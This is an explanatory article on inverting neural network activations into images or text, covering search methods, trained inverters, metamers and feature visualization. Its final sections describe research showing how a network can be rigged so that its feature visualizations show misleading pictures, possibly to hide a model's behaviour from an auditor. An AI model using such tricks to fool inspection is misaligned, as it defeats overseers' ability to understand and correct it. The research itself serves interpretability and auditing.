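# Turning a neural network's internal representations back into readable text or images

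## What it means to invert a representation

A neural network converts its input into lists of numbers called vectors. A language model does this for each piece of a sentence, and an image network does it for a picture. Every later step works on vectors, which look like long columns of decimals when printed. Inverting a representation means starting from a vector inside the network and finding an input that would produce it, or a description of such an input. Researchers do this to see what information about the input remains at a given stage. They also do it after editing a vector by hand, to see what sentence or picture the edited vector would correspond to.

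### From text and pictures to activations

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It holds a table with one vector for each vocabulary entry, the token's embedding. The model looks up the embedding of every token in the prompt and adds to each a vector that marks its position. The results then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, each layer adds two things to the vector at each position: the output of an attention step, which brings in information from other positions, and the output of a small network (an MLP) that works on each position by itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, write this as

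h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

h_(ℓ−1) stands for the vectors arriving from the layer below, and h′_ℓ for those vectors after attention has added its output. The vector at one layer and one position is an activation, so a three-token prompt in a model with 12 layers has 36 activations. Apart from a rescaling step, layers only add to the vectors they receive, so an activation equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, the model converts each activation into a probability for every token that might come next. Models that write from left to right compute each activation only from the tokens up to its position, so the activation at the last position can depend on the whole prompt, while the one at the first position can depend only on the first token.

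A digital picture consists of numbers, three colour intensities per pixel. The image networks in the older inversion work are convolutional, which means they slide small filters over the grid of pixels. Each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs, such as an edge at some angle. The network then sets negative responses to zero, keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood, rescales, and repeats these steps by applying new filters to the result. These intermediate maps are its activations. Keeping only the largest response loses information, because if the network passes on the highest of four neighbouring values, no later layer can work out from that value which of the four it was. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi turned a final code of 1,000 numbers back into pictures, while a colour picture 256 pixels on a side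 holds 196,608.

The function from an input to whichever representation someone is studying is the encoder. (Representation covers both activations and embeddings, including the single vector that some encoders produce for a whole text.) An input that the encoder maps to a given representation is a preimage of it. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, write enc(s) for the vector of a text s, and enc⁻¹ for a method that approximately undoes the encoding. To see what an edit f to the vector amounts to in words, they compute

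s′ = enc⁻¹(f(enc(s)))

The result s′ is a counterfactual input: an altered version of the original, made to show what would go with the altered vector.

Nobody can write down enc⁻¹ for a long chain of nonlinear steps, so many methods search for an input x that makes

distance(enc(x), v) + λ·R(x)

as small as possible. Here v is the vector to invert, R is a penalty on inputs that look unusual, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty is a prior, meaning an assumption about how inputs look. Other methods train a second model, an inverter, on many pairs of inputs and representations. An inverter has a prior too, but nobody wrote it down: it lies in whatever the model learned about ordinary sentences or pictures during training.

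### An encoder that adds two numbers

An encoder that adds two whole numbers, zero or larger, turns the input (4, 1) into the code 5. Five other inputs give the same code: (0, 5), (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (5, 0). All six are preimages of 5, and someone who sees only the code cannot tell which one was the input.

A prior will produce a single answer. Suppose it favours small numbers by penalising a² + b², and the search can pass through fractions, as it must to move in small steps. Among the pairs that add up to 5, (2.5, 2.5) has the smallest penalty, at 12.5, compared with 13 for (2, 3) and 17 for the true input, (4, 1). The method therefore returns a pair that the encoder does not accept as an input. Rounding does not identify a single valid pair, because (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (3, 3) are all equally far from (2.5, 2.5), and their codes are 4, 5, 5 and 6. With a squared distance and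 a prior weight of λ = 0.5, the lowest point of the whole expression is (2, 2), a valid input with the wrong code. A prior that rewarded zeros would have given (5, 0) or (0, 5). None of these settings recovers (4, 1), and more searching would not help.

If someone edits the code from 5 to 5.5, the method returns (2.75, 2.75), even though no two whole numbers add up to 5.5. Rounding gives (3, 3), whose code is 6. These numbers are more even than the original (4, 1) because of the prior, which evens out the two numbers whether or not anyone has edited the code.

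Real encoders present the same three obstacles: several inputs can match one representation, which of them the method returns depends on its assumptions, and some vectors match no input.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) showed that very different images can produce nearly the same activations at a given stage of an image network. They recorded a natural image's activations at one stage, then adjusted white noise until its activations at that stage matched. The correlations between the two sets of activations were near 1, and the network put both images in the same category. People asked to sort the generated images into 16 categories did worse when the matched stage was later. For the latest stages, many of the images looked like noise and people performed near chance.

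Some encoders lose less information. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) builds on a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that, under conditions the language model GPT-2 meets, no two prompts produce the same set of last-layer activations. Only one prompt therefore matches a given set, and the difficulty is finding it.

When many inputs fit a representation, readers have to work out which parts of a reconstruction came from the prior. Mahendran and Vedaldi's method, for example, favors images made of smooth patches, so smoothness in its reconstructions is not evidence that the network preserved any. Material added by a trained inverter is harder to spot because it can be as specific as a name or a date. A confabulation is a specific claim in a reconstruction that nothing in the representation supports, such as "the first number was 2" in the toy case.

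An activation may have no valid input that produces it, which matters more for text than for images. Rounding a pixel intensity of 127.4 to 127 makes no visible difference, but no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog", and rounding a vector to the nearest token can change what it does. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) make the general point with a counting argument. One could in principle list all possible prompts, and each leads to particular points in the space of activations. They call the rest of the space holes. They also prove that adding a steering vector, which researchers use to change what a model does next, almost surely moves the activation into a hole, so no prompt produces exactly that activation. Similarly, adding a random decimal to 5 will almost never give a whole number.

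The theorem concerns only exact equality. A code of 5.0001 has no preimage either, but (4, 1) is a very good answer to it. Mishra and colleagues leave for later work how close steered activations come to ordinary ones, and their proof does not cover quantisation, which stores a network's numbers at low precision. The worrying case in practice is an edit large enough to produce an off-distribution vector, one unlike anything the network computes from ordinary inputs. An inverter has not been trained on such vectors but will still produce a fluent sentence.

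### Present, used, and able to change the output

A researcher may take a good reconstruction as evidence that the representation contains some piece of information, that the network uses that information, or that changing it would change the output.

A representation can contain information that the next stage of the network doesn't use, and changing information that it does use may not change the output. Suppose a toy encoder takes two numbers and passes on their sum and a copy of the first, so that (4, 1) becomes (5, 4). The representation can be inverted exactly, because the first input is 4 and the second is 5 − 4 = 1. Suppose the next stage ignores the copy and prints "large" if the sum is above 3. Changing the copy then has no effect on the output. Changing the sum from 5 to 4 has no effect either, but changing it to 2 does.

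Barez and colleagues describe "leftover" information in real networks, which remains from earlier processing but is never used by later computation. They are discussing probes, small classifiers trained to predict some property (a word's part of speech, say) from an activation, but their remarks also apply to inversion. A successful probe is evidence that the activation contains information about the property, but not that later computation uses it. Even the evidence that the information is present can mislead, because a powerful enough probe can work out the property from loosely related cues or from noise.

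Testing use requires an intervention. Elazar and colleagues, in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), removed a property from a model's activations and watched whether its behaviour changed. In the simplest version, a probe supplies a direction w along which the property varies, and the researcher subtracts from the activation h its component along that direction:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

A model may not rely on a property for its main task even when probes can read that property with high accuracy. One test of reliance is to remove the property from the representation and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Another, activation patching, copies the relevant component from a run where the property holds into a run where it does not, and checks whether the second run's output changes. Neither test is conclusive. Barez and colleagues point out that behaviour may survive a removal because the network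 holds the same information elsewhere, and that a removal can also damage other information.

The same gap appears when the result is an explanation in words. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), call an interpretation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's actual reasoning. An interpretation can be either without the other, and they think confusing the two is dangerous. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, give an example involving a verbalizer, a language model that receives another model's activation and describes it in words. When asked which country a person named in the prompt comes from, the verbalizer can answer from its own training even if the activation carries only the text of the prompt. The answer may well be correct,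 but it is no evidence that the first model had that information. Faithfulness is also harder to measure than plausibility because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers rely on proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results of these proxies can differ by task and model.

### The round-trip check

The most common test of a reconstruction is to encode it again and measure its distance from the original representation. In the toy case, (2, 2) fails this round-trip check because its code is 4, but (2, 3) passes even though it is also the wrong input.

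A raw distance means little without a scale. Mahendran and Vedaldi divided theirs by the average distance between the codes of 100 different photographs, and Feather and colleagues required a match far better than that between randomly chosen pairs. The result also depends on what goes back through the encoder. The point (2.5, 2.5) has a code of exactly 5, so it would pass a check run before rounding. Słowikowski and Majewski therefore search through continuous vectors but choose a token before measuring how well it reproduces the GPT-2 activation. The accumulated error stayed around 10⁻¹¹ for prompts recovered without a mistake. One wrong token made it jump, and by the end of the prompt the error was roughly ten orders of magnitude larger than for a correct recovery. Because different prompts have different activations, the check can flag a failed recovery without access to the original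 text.

Some encoders map several inputs to the same representation. With such an encoder, a reconstruction can re-encode to the original representation, or close to it, and still differ from the original input. The representation determines a detail of the input only if every input with that representation shares the detail. For example, if an encoder adds two non-negative whole numbers, six ordered pairs produce 5, so the representation determines their sum but neither number.

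The check runs only the encoder, the part of the network that comes before the representation, so it doesn't measure what later layers do with the vector. It therefore cannot support claims about how the network uses the representation or how changing it would affect the output.

In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016) gave the image network VGG-19 random weights, so that it had learned nothing about objects. They then inverted its activations, without any prior for natural images, and recovered recognisable photographs from every convolutional and pooling layer. The reconstructions were better than those from the trained version, whose deepest pooling layer rarely yielded even the contours. For their best network, they drew several sets of random weights at each layer and kept the set that reconstructed one picture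 of a monkey most closely. Purely random weights, without this selection, also gave a lower reconstruction error than trained ones.

*Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* (2017) reports the same ordering using a trained inverter instead of a search. It suggests that training may make a network harder to invert because the network discards what it does not need for classification and stores the rest in a form that is harder to turn back into a picture.

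## Recovering a photograph from an image network's activations

Researchers were inverting neural networks in the 1980s, but their methods included no assumption about how pictures look. In 2015 Mahendran and Vedaldi added such an assumption, called a prior, and inverted a deep network trained on photographs. Their method searches for an image whose activations match the ones given. Most later methods either keep this search and change the prior, or replace the search with a second network trained to reconstruct the image from its activations.

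### Searching for a matching picture

Their network was a close copy of AlexNet, which learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories from 1.2 million photographs in the ImageNet collection. They passed a photograph through it, recorded the activations v at one layer, and looked for an image x that made this sum small:

‖enc(x) − v‖² / ‖v‖² + λ₁·R₁(x) + λ₂·R₂(x)

The fraction measures the mismatch between the two sets of activations and is 0 for a perfect match. R₁ adds up the sixth powers of the pixel values after subtracting their mean. A pixel twice as far from the mean costs 64 times as much, so this penalty hardly touches ordinary intensities and strongly discourages extreme ones. R₂, the total variation, compares each pixel with its neighbours to the right and below:

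R₂(x) = Σ ((x_(i,j+1) − x_(i,j))² + (x_(i+1,j) − x_(i,j))²)^(β/2)

The exponent β determines how the penalty applies to edges. When β = 1, a rise of 100 in brightness along a row of pixels adds 100 to the penalty, whether it happens in one jump or in ten steps of 10. When β = 2, the single jump adds 10,000 and the ten steps together add 1,000. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that β = 1 left isolated spikes in the picture, because pooling lets the network skip many positions. They chose β = 2, which removed the spikes but blurred the edges.

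The search starts from random noise. Running this image through the network gives its activations and so the mismatch, and its pixels give the two penalties. Backpropagation then works backwards through the layers to find how much the total, E, would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter. Training uses the same calculation to adjust a network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change:

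μ ← 0.9·μ − η·∇E(x)

x ← x + μ

∇E(x) is the list of those slopes, one for each pixel and colour, and η is the step size. The running total μ keeps the image moving in directions on which several recent rounds agree. After a few hundred rounds the step size drops tenfold, and the search continues until it converges. Starting again from different noise gives a different reconstruction. (Replacing the mismatch with the response of one unit turns the same search into a way of making pictures that excite that unit.)

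Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed 100 photographs from the activations at 20 points in an image network. Reconstructions from the first few layers were almost intact, and those from all the convolutional layers still looked photographic, though they became fuzzier in deeper layers. The last three layers are fully connected, so every number in them can depend on the whole picture. Reconstructions from these layers contained parts of the original in new arrangements. For a photograph of a flamingo, reconstructions from the deepest layers showed several copies of the bird, or of pieces of it, at different places and sizes.

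They also inverted some of the activations separately. AlexNet's early filters form two groups that do not exchange information for the first several layers. Inverting one group's activations recovered mainly colour, while inverting the other's recovered sharper edges and brightness.

The round-trip error was a poor guide to how recognisable a picture was. At the chosen penalty weights, the last layer had the lowest average error in the network, 8.5%, even though its pictures were the vaguest. The near-perfect copies from the first layer had an error of 10%. Weakening the smoothness penalty a hundredfold cut the last layer's error to 5.3%, but with a very weak penalty the images barely resembled photographs.

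Many reconstructions also had large green patches. Mahendran and Vedaldi attributed these to the network, because the penalties treat all colours alike and the green remained when they weakened the smoothness penalty. Green also appeared in the reconstructions of ten further photographs that contained none. An inverter trained on the same deep layers recovered the original colours, so the layers had not lost them.

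### An inverter that returns an average

In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2016), Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate inverter f for each layer of a nearly identical AlexNet. They trained each inverter on activations v from ImageNet photographs x to reduce the average of ‖x − f(v)‖², the squared difference between the photograph and its reconstruction. This error compares pixels, whereas the search compares activations. Training is slow, but each reconstruction then takes about 5 milliseconds, compared with 6 seconds for the search.

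Squared error determines what the best possible inverter returns. Suppose the photographs that produce an activation v are x₁, x₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, …. The inverter sees only v, so it must give the same answer f for all of them, and its expected error is Σ pₖ‖xₖ − f‖². Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives

f = Σ pₖxₖ

This is the average of all the photographs that fit, weighted by how common they are. Dosovitskiy and Brox call it the expected preimage.

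If a pixel is black (0) in half of the matching photographs and white (255) in the other half, mid-grey (127.5) gives the lowest average squared error. The squared error for grey is always about 16,300, while for white it is zero half the time and 65,025 otherwise, or about 32,500 on average. The inverter therefore learns to return grey even if no matching photograph has a grey pixel there. In the same way, an edge whose position varies between the photographs becomes a smear, so blur indicates how much the activation leaves undetermined. The average need not be a preimage itself. If the matching photographs show a bird on the left or on the right, their average shows two faint birds, and the network may well compute a different activation from it.

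Pictures reconstructed from the convolutional layers were close to the originals, with less fine detail at each layer. The pixel error roughly doubled at the first fully connected layer. From that layer on, the pictures were blurred but still had the right colours and large objects in roughly the right place. To estimate how much of the loss came from training AlexNet to classify, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained the encoder and inverter together to reproduce the picture. The errors at the higher layers then fell sharply, so layers of that size can hold far more of a picture than they do in a network trained to classify.

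Their test with an apple shows that colour information reaches the last layer. They changed the hue of a red apple to make green and blue copies. The network labelled the red, green and blue pictures a pomegranate, a Granny Smith apple and a croquet ball, each with a probability above 0.9. The inverter recovered the colour each time from the last layer's 1,000 scores, one per category. The reconstruction depended less on the five highest scores than on the other 995, so most of the information lay in the lower-scoring categories. The network's final step turns these scores into probabilities and loses only a constant common to all of them, so the class probabilities are enough to recover a picture's colour and rough layout.

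The green patches are weak evidence about what the network kept, because an image can match the last layer's code to within 8.5% and still have the wrong colours.

A trained inverter can also supply colours that the representation doesn't contain. Dosovitskiy and Brox inverted HOG, an older hand-designed description of an image that records the directions of edges. They computed it from greyscale copies, but the inverter still produced colour pictures. It often got sky, sea, grass and trees right, left some people grey, and occasionally chose a wrong colour. Dosovitskiy and Brox also gave their AlexNet inverters vectors that didn't come from any photograph, drawing each entry at random from the values it takes for real photographs. The inverters for the fully connected layers turned these vectors into somewhat realistic pictures.

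### Several pictures for one activation

An average hides how the matching photographs differ. Nash, Kushman and Williams (2018), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, trained inverters that assign a probability to every possible picture given the activation:

p(x | v) = Π p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, v)

The model predicts the picture's values one at a time, from left to right and top to bottom, using the activation and the values already chosen. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the true picture. Squared error is the special case in which the distribution is a symmetrical bell curve around a single image. Because this model allows many separate possibilities, sampling from it repeatedly produces different sharp pictures instead of a blur.

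They tested it on small classifiers for handwritten digits, house numbers and the everyday objects in the CIFAR-10 collection. Samples from the first convolutional layer were almost indistinguishable from the input. Samples from the second varied in fine detail, and those from the fully connected layer varied much more, especially for CIFAR-10, though they kept the colours and scene textures.

The same models give a lower bound on the mutual information between picture and activation, which is the amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the picture:

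I(x; v) ≥ H(x) + average of log p(x | v)

H(x) is the uncertainty about the image before the activation is known. The bound fell most between the two convolutional layers, although the samples changed most visibly in later layers. Nash and colleagues suggest that people may be poor judges of visual information. The bound also depends on the density model, and it drops too far wherever that model predicts badly.

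Diffusion models made the same approach work for large photographs. A diffusion model learns to remove a little noise from a picture, and by repeating this step it can turn pure noise into a new picture. In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (2021), Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent trained such models to take a network's representation as an extra input at each step. They then generated several pictures from one representation. They argue that the representation encodes whatever the pictures have in common, but not what varies greatly between them.

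In the toy example, a good sampler for the code 5 would return various pairs that sum to 5, such as (4, 1) on one draw and (0, 5) or (2, 3) on others.

Bordes and colleagues used this to test a common belief about self-supervised networks, which learn from photographs without labels. Many of these networks learn to give similar vectors to differently cropped or recoloured copies of a photograph, so people had assumed that their representations ignore such changes. The networks are trained with a small extra part at the end, the projector, which engineers usually discard afterwards. Samples generated from the projector's output kept only the general subject. Samples generated from the layer before it, which people actually use, were also consistent in the object's size, the background colours and whether the picture was in colour. Classification was about 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate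 with that layer than with the projector's output.

Agreement between samples can still come from the prior. An inverter trained on many photographs of lawns may make the grass green in every sample, even from features that encode only brightness. Changing a detail in the original photograph and inverting again tests whether that detail came from the prior or the activation. Recolouring the grass purple at the same brightness would leave these features unchanged, so the reconstructed grass would stay green. When Dosovitskiy and Brox recoloured the apple, the reconstruction changed too, so the activation did contain colour information. Variation between samples is also ambiguous, because an inverter can fail to use information that is present.

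### How well the reconstructions match

For their round-trip check, Bordes and colleagues ranked 50,000 photographs by how close their representations were to the sample's. The photograph used to produce the sample almost always came first, with an average rank of 1.00 for one self-supervised network and 1.01 for another.

The results are less favourable when measured by distance instead of rank. Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, tested a version of the same inverter on ResNet-50, a classifier trained on labelled data. Over 200 photographs, the mean squared distance between the target vector and the vector of the generated picture was 277. The nearest other photograph in the datasets was on average only 71 away from the target. A generated picture can lie closer to its source than to any other photograph and still be further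 from that source than another real photograph is.

Their own method is also a search, and it uses a ready-made diffusion model as its prior. At each denoising step it estimates the finished picture, encodes it, measures the squared distance to the target and adjusts the next step to reduce that distance. This brought the mean down to 8.6 and took about two and a half hours per picture. Three graduate students compared the results with the original photographs, and about 17% of their ratings for ResNet-50 were "unrecognisable".

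For an image encoder from CLIP, a system that maps pictures and captions into one space of vectors, about 90% of the generated pictures had recognisable main objects. Some failed even though their encodings were very close to those of the originals. In one case, nobody could make out the grey fox in the generated picture. Shirahama and colleagues suggest that CLIP's concept of a grey fox may be immature, but they also say that their decoder has room for improvement. A low distance between encodings is not enough to determine which of these caused the failure.

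The distance did reveal vectors that no picture seems to match. When the researchers inverted the vectors of captions, the results looked nothing like the photographs the captions described, and the mean squared distance was 66, compared with less than 0.1 for the vectors of photographs in a repeat run. The decoder still produced a sensible picture when they made a photograph's vector 20% longer or shorter, so they conclude that the decoder was working and that no real images lie near the captions' vectors.

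Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025), in *FeatInv*, trained diffusion inverters on the last map of activations that still records where things are in the picture. They generated 10,000 pictures for each of three classifiers and compared them with the originals:

| Classifier | Median cosine similarity of activations | Original's top category still first | Original's top category in the first five |
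|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.40 | 63% | 87% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76% | 94% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81% | 95% |

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The pictures from ConvNeXt and SwinV2 closely resemble the originals, down to colours and fine detail, but their activations match only loosely, and for ResNet50 the top category changed in more than a third of the pictures. When the inverter received only the average of the map over all positions, the similarity fell to 0.18 or less and the top category stayed the same in about a fifth of cases.

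Neukirch and colleagues also mixed the maps of two photographs. The similarity was usually lowest for an equal mixture, which suggests that the average of two maps often doesn't correspond to a natural picture. They would like a way to detect maps that the inverter can't handle.

Much of the recent work on decoding vision encoders aims to build better image generators. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) trains a decoder on the features of DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder whose weights stay fixed. It reports a reconstruction FID of 0.49 (lower is better), which beats Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. FID compares the statistics of a whole collection of reconstructions with those of the originals, rather than each picture with its own original, so a decoder can score well while getting individual textures wrong. *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation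 Autoencoders* (2026), which uses the newer DINOv3, therefore adds three measures that compare each reconstruction with its original: PSNR for pixel error, SSIM for local structure, and LPIPS for distance in the activations of another network.

*Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) finds that such fixed encoders contain the low-level detail a decoder needs, and that combining their last several layers improves the reconstruction. This is less surprising given the size of the encoder's output. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) points out that a basic CLIP model turns a picture of 224 × 224 × 3 values into 14 × 14 × 768 features. Both the picture and the features therefore contain 150,528 numbers.

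*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* uses the quality of a reconstruction to measure how much information about the image the features preserve. This works only if the reconstruction method is good. In *Readout Representation* (2025), searches for an image matching the features of a larger CLIP model, with an untrained image-generating network as the prior, often ended in a single uniform colour. These failures tell us little about CLIP, because a better search might have recovered the image from the same features.

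### Matching activations without a prior

Feather and colleagues made their model metamers, the noise-like images with matched activations, using a search much like Mahendran and Vedaldi's but without the prior. The search reduced only the mismatch ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, where A is the photograph's activations and A′ is the new image's. Each search took 24,000 steps. To decide whether to keep an image, they compared its match with those of a million random pairs of training pictures on three measures.

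The researchers started from 400 photographs, 25 in each of 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and knife. Participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. With ordinary photographs, people in an earlier laboratory version were right 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing, and the online participants did at least as well. Two experiments with 22 and 21 participants covered ten networks, and the fall to near-chance recognition appeared in all of them. The wrong answers showed no reliable pattern of mistaking one kind of object for another.

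In these networks, each stage depends only on the stage before it. If the photograph and the noise produce matching activations at one stage, everything the network computes afterwards is also nearly the same for both. Later activations therefore can't be used to distinguish them, so a recognisable reconstruction from a late layer depends partly on the prior.

Feather and colleagues tested this by adding Mahendran and Vedaldi's two penalties to the search on AlexNet. People recognised the resulting images more often, though still far less often than photographs. The penalties also made the activations harder to match. At the earliest stage they tried, only 2 of 400 images met their criteria under the strongest smoothness penalty.

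Changing the network helped more than the penalties did. An adversarial example is a picture with a small alteration that changes a network's answer but makes no difference to a person. Networks trained on such pictures with the correct labels produced more recognisable metamers without any prior, while networks trained on random alterations of the same size did not. How recognisable a reconstruction is therefore depends on both the network and the prior.

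Other networks also mostly misclassified metamers from the late stages of a standard ResNet50. Pictures from a diffusion inverter fare much better. When Neukirch and colleagues gave ResNet50 pictures they had made from SwinV2's activations, its top category was the same as for the original image 77% of the time. The two experiments used different networks and very different standards of matching, so the comparison is rough. But it fits the idea that a diffusion prior keeps the search to natural-looking pictures, which different networks tend to classify the same way.

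The metamers show that an image can produce the same late activations as a photograph of a flamingo even if a person would see no flamingo in it. They don't refute the claim that a late activation carries the content of a photograph. If the input is known to be a photograph, as it is when inverters are trained and when people normally use the network, its late activations may still be enough to identify the object.

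Not all matching images are noise. Feather and colleagues warn that their search may not sample the possible metamers evenly. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses a gradient-free method to search for images that leave a network's response unchanged. Its late-layer images were further from the original photographs than metamers are, but other networks classified them far more accurately. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) keeps the gradient search but matches several networks at once, switching between them every few steps. Late-layer metamers of a single network were again unrecognisable, but those matched to several networks could look natural with a suitable search procedure.

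## Pictures synthesised to excite a single unit

Feature visualization uses the same kind of search as Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversion, but instead of matching a photograph, it looks for a picture that makes a unit respond as strongly as possible. The unit can be a single neuron or a whole filter, whose response is averaged over the picture. Researchers then use the picture to guess what the unit responds to. A round-trip check is of little use because the search has already made sure that the picture excites the unit. That doesn't show whether the same features excite the unit in ordinary photographs.

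### From noise to a picture

As in inversion, the search starts from random noise and uses backpropagation to adjust the pixels, but each step now moves the picture x uphill on the unit's response a(x):

x ← x + η·∇a(x)

The same search works for a direction, a weighted sum of several neurons' responses. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, applied it to GoogLeNet (Inception V1), an image network trained on ImageNet. When they added a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron, the search produced a black-and-white mosaic. Random directions also often gave interpretable pictures, but less often than single neurons did. For an output category, they preferred to raise the raw score rather than the probability the network computes from it, because the easiest way to raise the probability is often to make the other categories less likely.

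Without constraints on the image, the search produces fine, meaningless patterns. To see how this can happen, suppose a unit's response is s + 3c, where s is the strength of a smooth pattern and c is the strength of a fine checkerboard. In photographs, s often reaches 10 and c rarely exceeds 0.1, so the unit responds mainly to the smooth pattern. But the slope is 1 for s and 3 for c, so each step of the search adds three times as much checkerboard as smooth pattern.

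Olah and colleagues don't fully understand why real networks have such slopes. Part of the cause seems to be pooling and filters that skip positions, which both leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They also think these patterns are closely related to adversarial examples. If the search runs long enough, some of what the neuron detects tends to appear too, but the noise dominates the image.

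One remedy is to penalise fine detail. In the toy case, a search that maximises s + 3c − ½(s² + 30c²) stops at s = 1 and c = 0.1, and the picture is now mostly smooth. Mahendran and Vedaldi's total variation is one such penalty, and blurring the picture after every step has a similar effect. The drawback is again that edges blur, even when the unit responds to sharp ones.

Researchers can also shift, rotate or rescale the picture at random before each step. Shifting a one-pixel checkerboard sideways by one pixel turns it into its own negative, so a step that strengthens the pattern in one position weakens it in the other. A large shape hardly changes under the same shift. Olah and colleagues found that even small random changes work well, especially when combined with a penalty on fine detail.

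Learned priors produce the most realistic pictures, for example when the search runs over the inputs of a model that generates photographs. As with trained inverters, it can be unclear which details came from the prior.

In GoogLeNet, pictures made this way show edges for units in the early layers, then textures, patterns and finally parts of objects in deeper layers, according to Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), which announced the article.

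### What people can predict from the pictures

The simplest alternative is to search a collection of photographs for the ones that excite the unit most. Olah and colleagues argued that synthetic pictures are better because they separate what excites the unit from what merely occurs alongside it. Photographs of dogs' faces nearly always contain dogs' eyes, so they may not show whether the face or the eyes excite the unit.

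Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people could use the pictures to predict what excites a unit. In each trial, participants saw reference images that strongly excited a unit of Inception V1 and others that produced its lowest responses, then chose which of two new photographs also excited it strongly. The references were either synthetic pictures made by Olah and colleagues' method or natural photographs.

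In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with natural ones. Without references, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. They were also more confident with natural references and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment, 23 people chose correctly 72% of the time with synthetic references and 91% with natural ones. Experts did no better than lay people, and units that looked especially easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones.

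These figures are probably close to the best people can do, because one of the two photographs came from the top of the unit's range and the other from the bottom. Borowski and colleagues defend testing natural references on natural photographs, which may seem unfair, by arguing that people mainly want to explain how networks behave on natural inputs.

The experiment doesn't directly test the claim about causes, since someone could pick the right photograph using a feature that merely accompanies the cause. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore asked people to predict the effect of an intervention. They took a photograph that strongly excites a unit and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. They placed the square where it reduced the unit's response most in one copy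 and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that still excited the unit more.

The study involved 323 online participants and two experts, who were its first authors. Each online participant saw only one kind of reference. They chose correctly about 67% of the time with synthetic pictures, 66 to 67% with photographs and other kinds of reference, and 60% with no references at all. The experts did only 1 to 6 percentage points better. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered, without using any references, gives the correct answer 63% of the time.

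The synthetic pictures helped a little, but no more than photographs did, even on a task chosen to bring out their supposed advantage. Results varied widely between units. People did well on a unit that responded to a clear yellow-and-black pattern, but close to chance on many others. A fixed square is a crude way to remove a feature, and smaller or better-shaped interventions might show a greater benefit from the synthetic pictures.

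### Building a network with misleading visualizations

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone who can modify a network can make its visualizations show almost anything. (Three of the researchers worked on all three studies, so they are not independent.) Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. The aim is a new unit A that behaves like F on photographs but whose visualization shows a doughnut. This takes a detector E, which outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a picture from a visualization search. With k a constant at least as large as either unit's response, the circuit computes

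B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

Let D = 7, F = 30 and k = 100. For a photograph, E = 1, so B = 0, C = 30 and A = 30, the same as F. During a visualization search, E = 0, so B = 7, C = 0 and A = 7, the same as D. Small changes to the picture then affect A only through D, so the search moves towards a picture of a doughnut.

Visualizations are easy to detect because the search starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network as the detector, and it was 99.49% accurate on held-out images. They gave every unit in the last layer of Inception V1 the visualization of a different unit, and the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also replaced the detector with a hand-set filter and made a unit's visualization show the Mona Lisa.

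Their second method needs no detector. A visualization usually excites a unit far more than any photograph does, so they added an extra term to the unit's output:

ȳ = y + max(0, g(x) − t)

Here y is the original output, g(x) is the response of an added filter, and t is a threshold that g(x) doesn't exceed on natural images. The extra term is zero for those images but dominates the visualization search. In ResNet-50, this gave all 512 units of one layer nearly the same visualization without changing the network's accuracy.

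A company might use such methods to hide a model's behaviour from an outside auditor. Geirhos and colleagues don't know whether this will become realistic. They concede that a known trick is easy to detect, although a new one could replace it. They mainly wanted to show that a unit's visualization can be unrelated to how the unit responds to photographs.

### Comparing paths through an ordinary network

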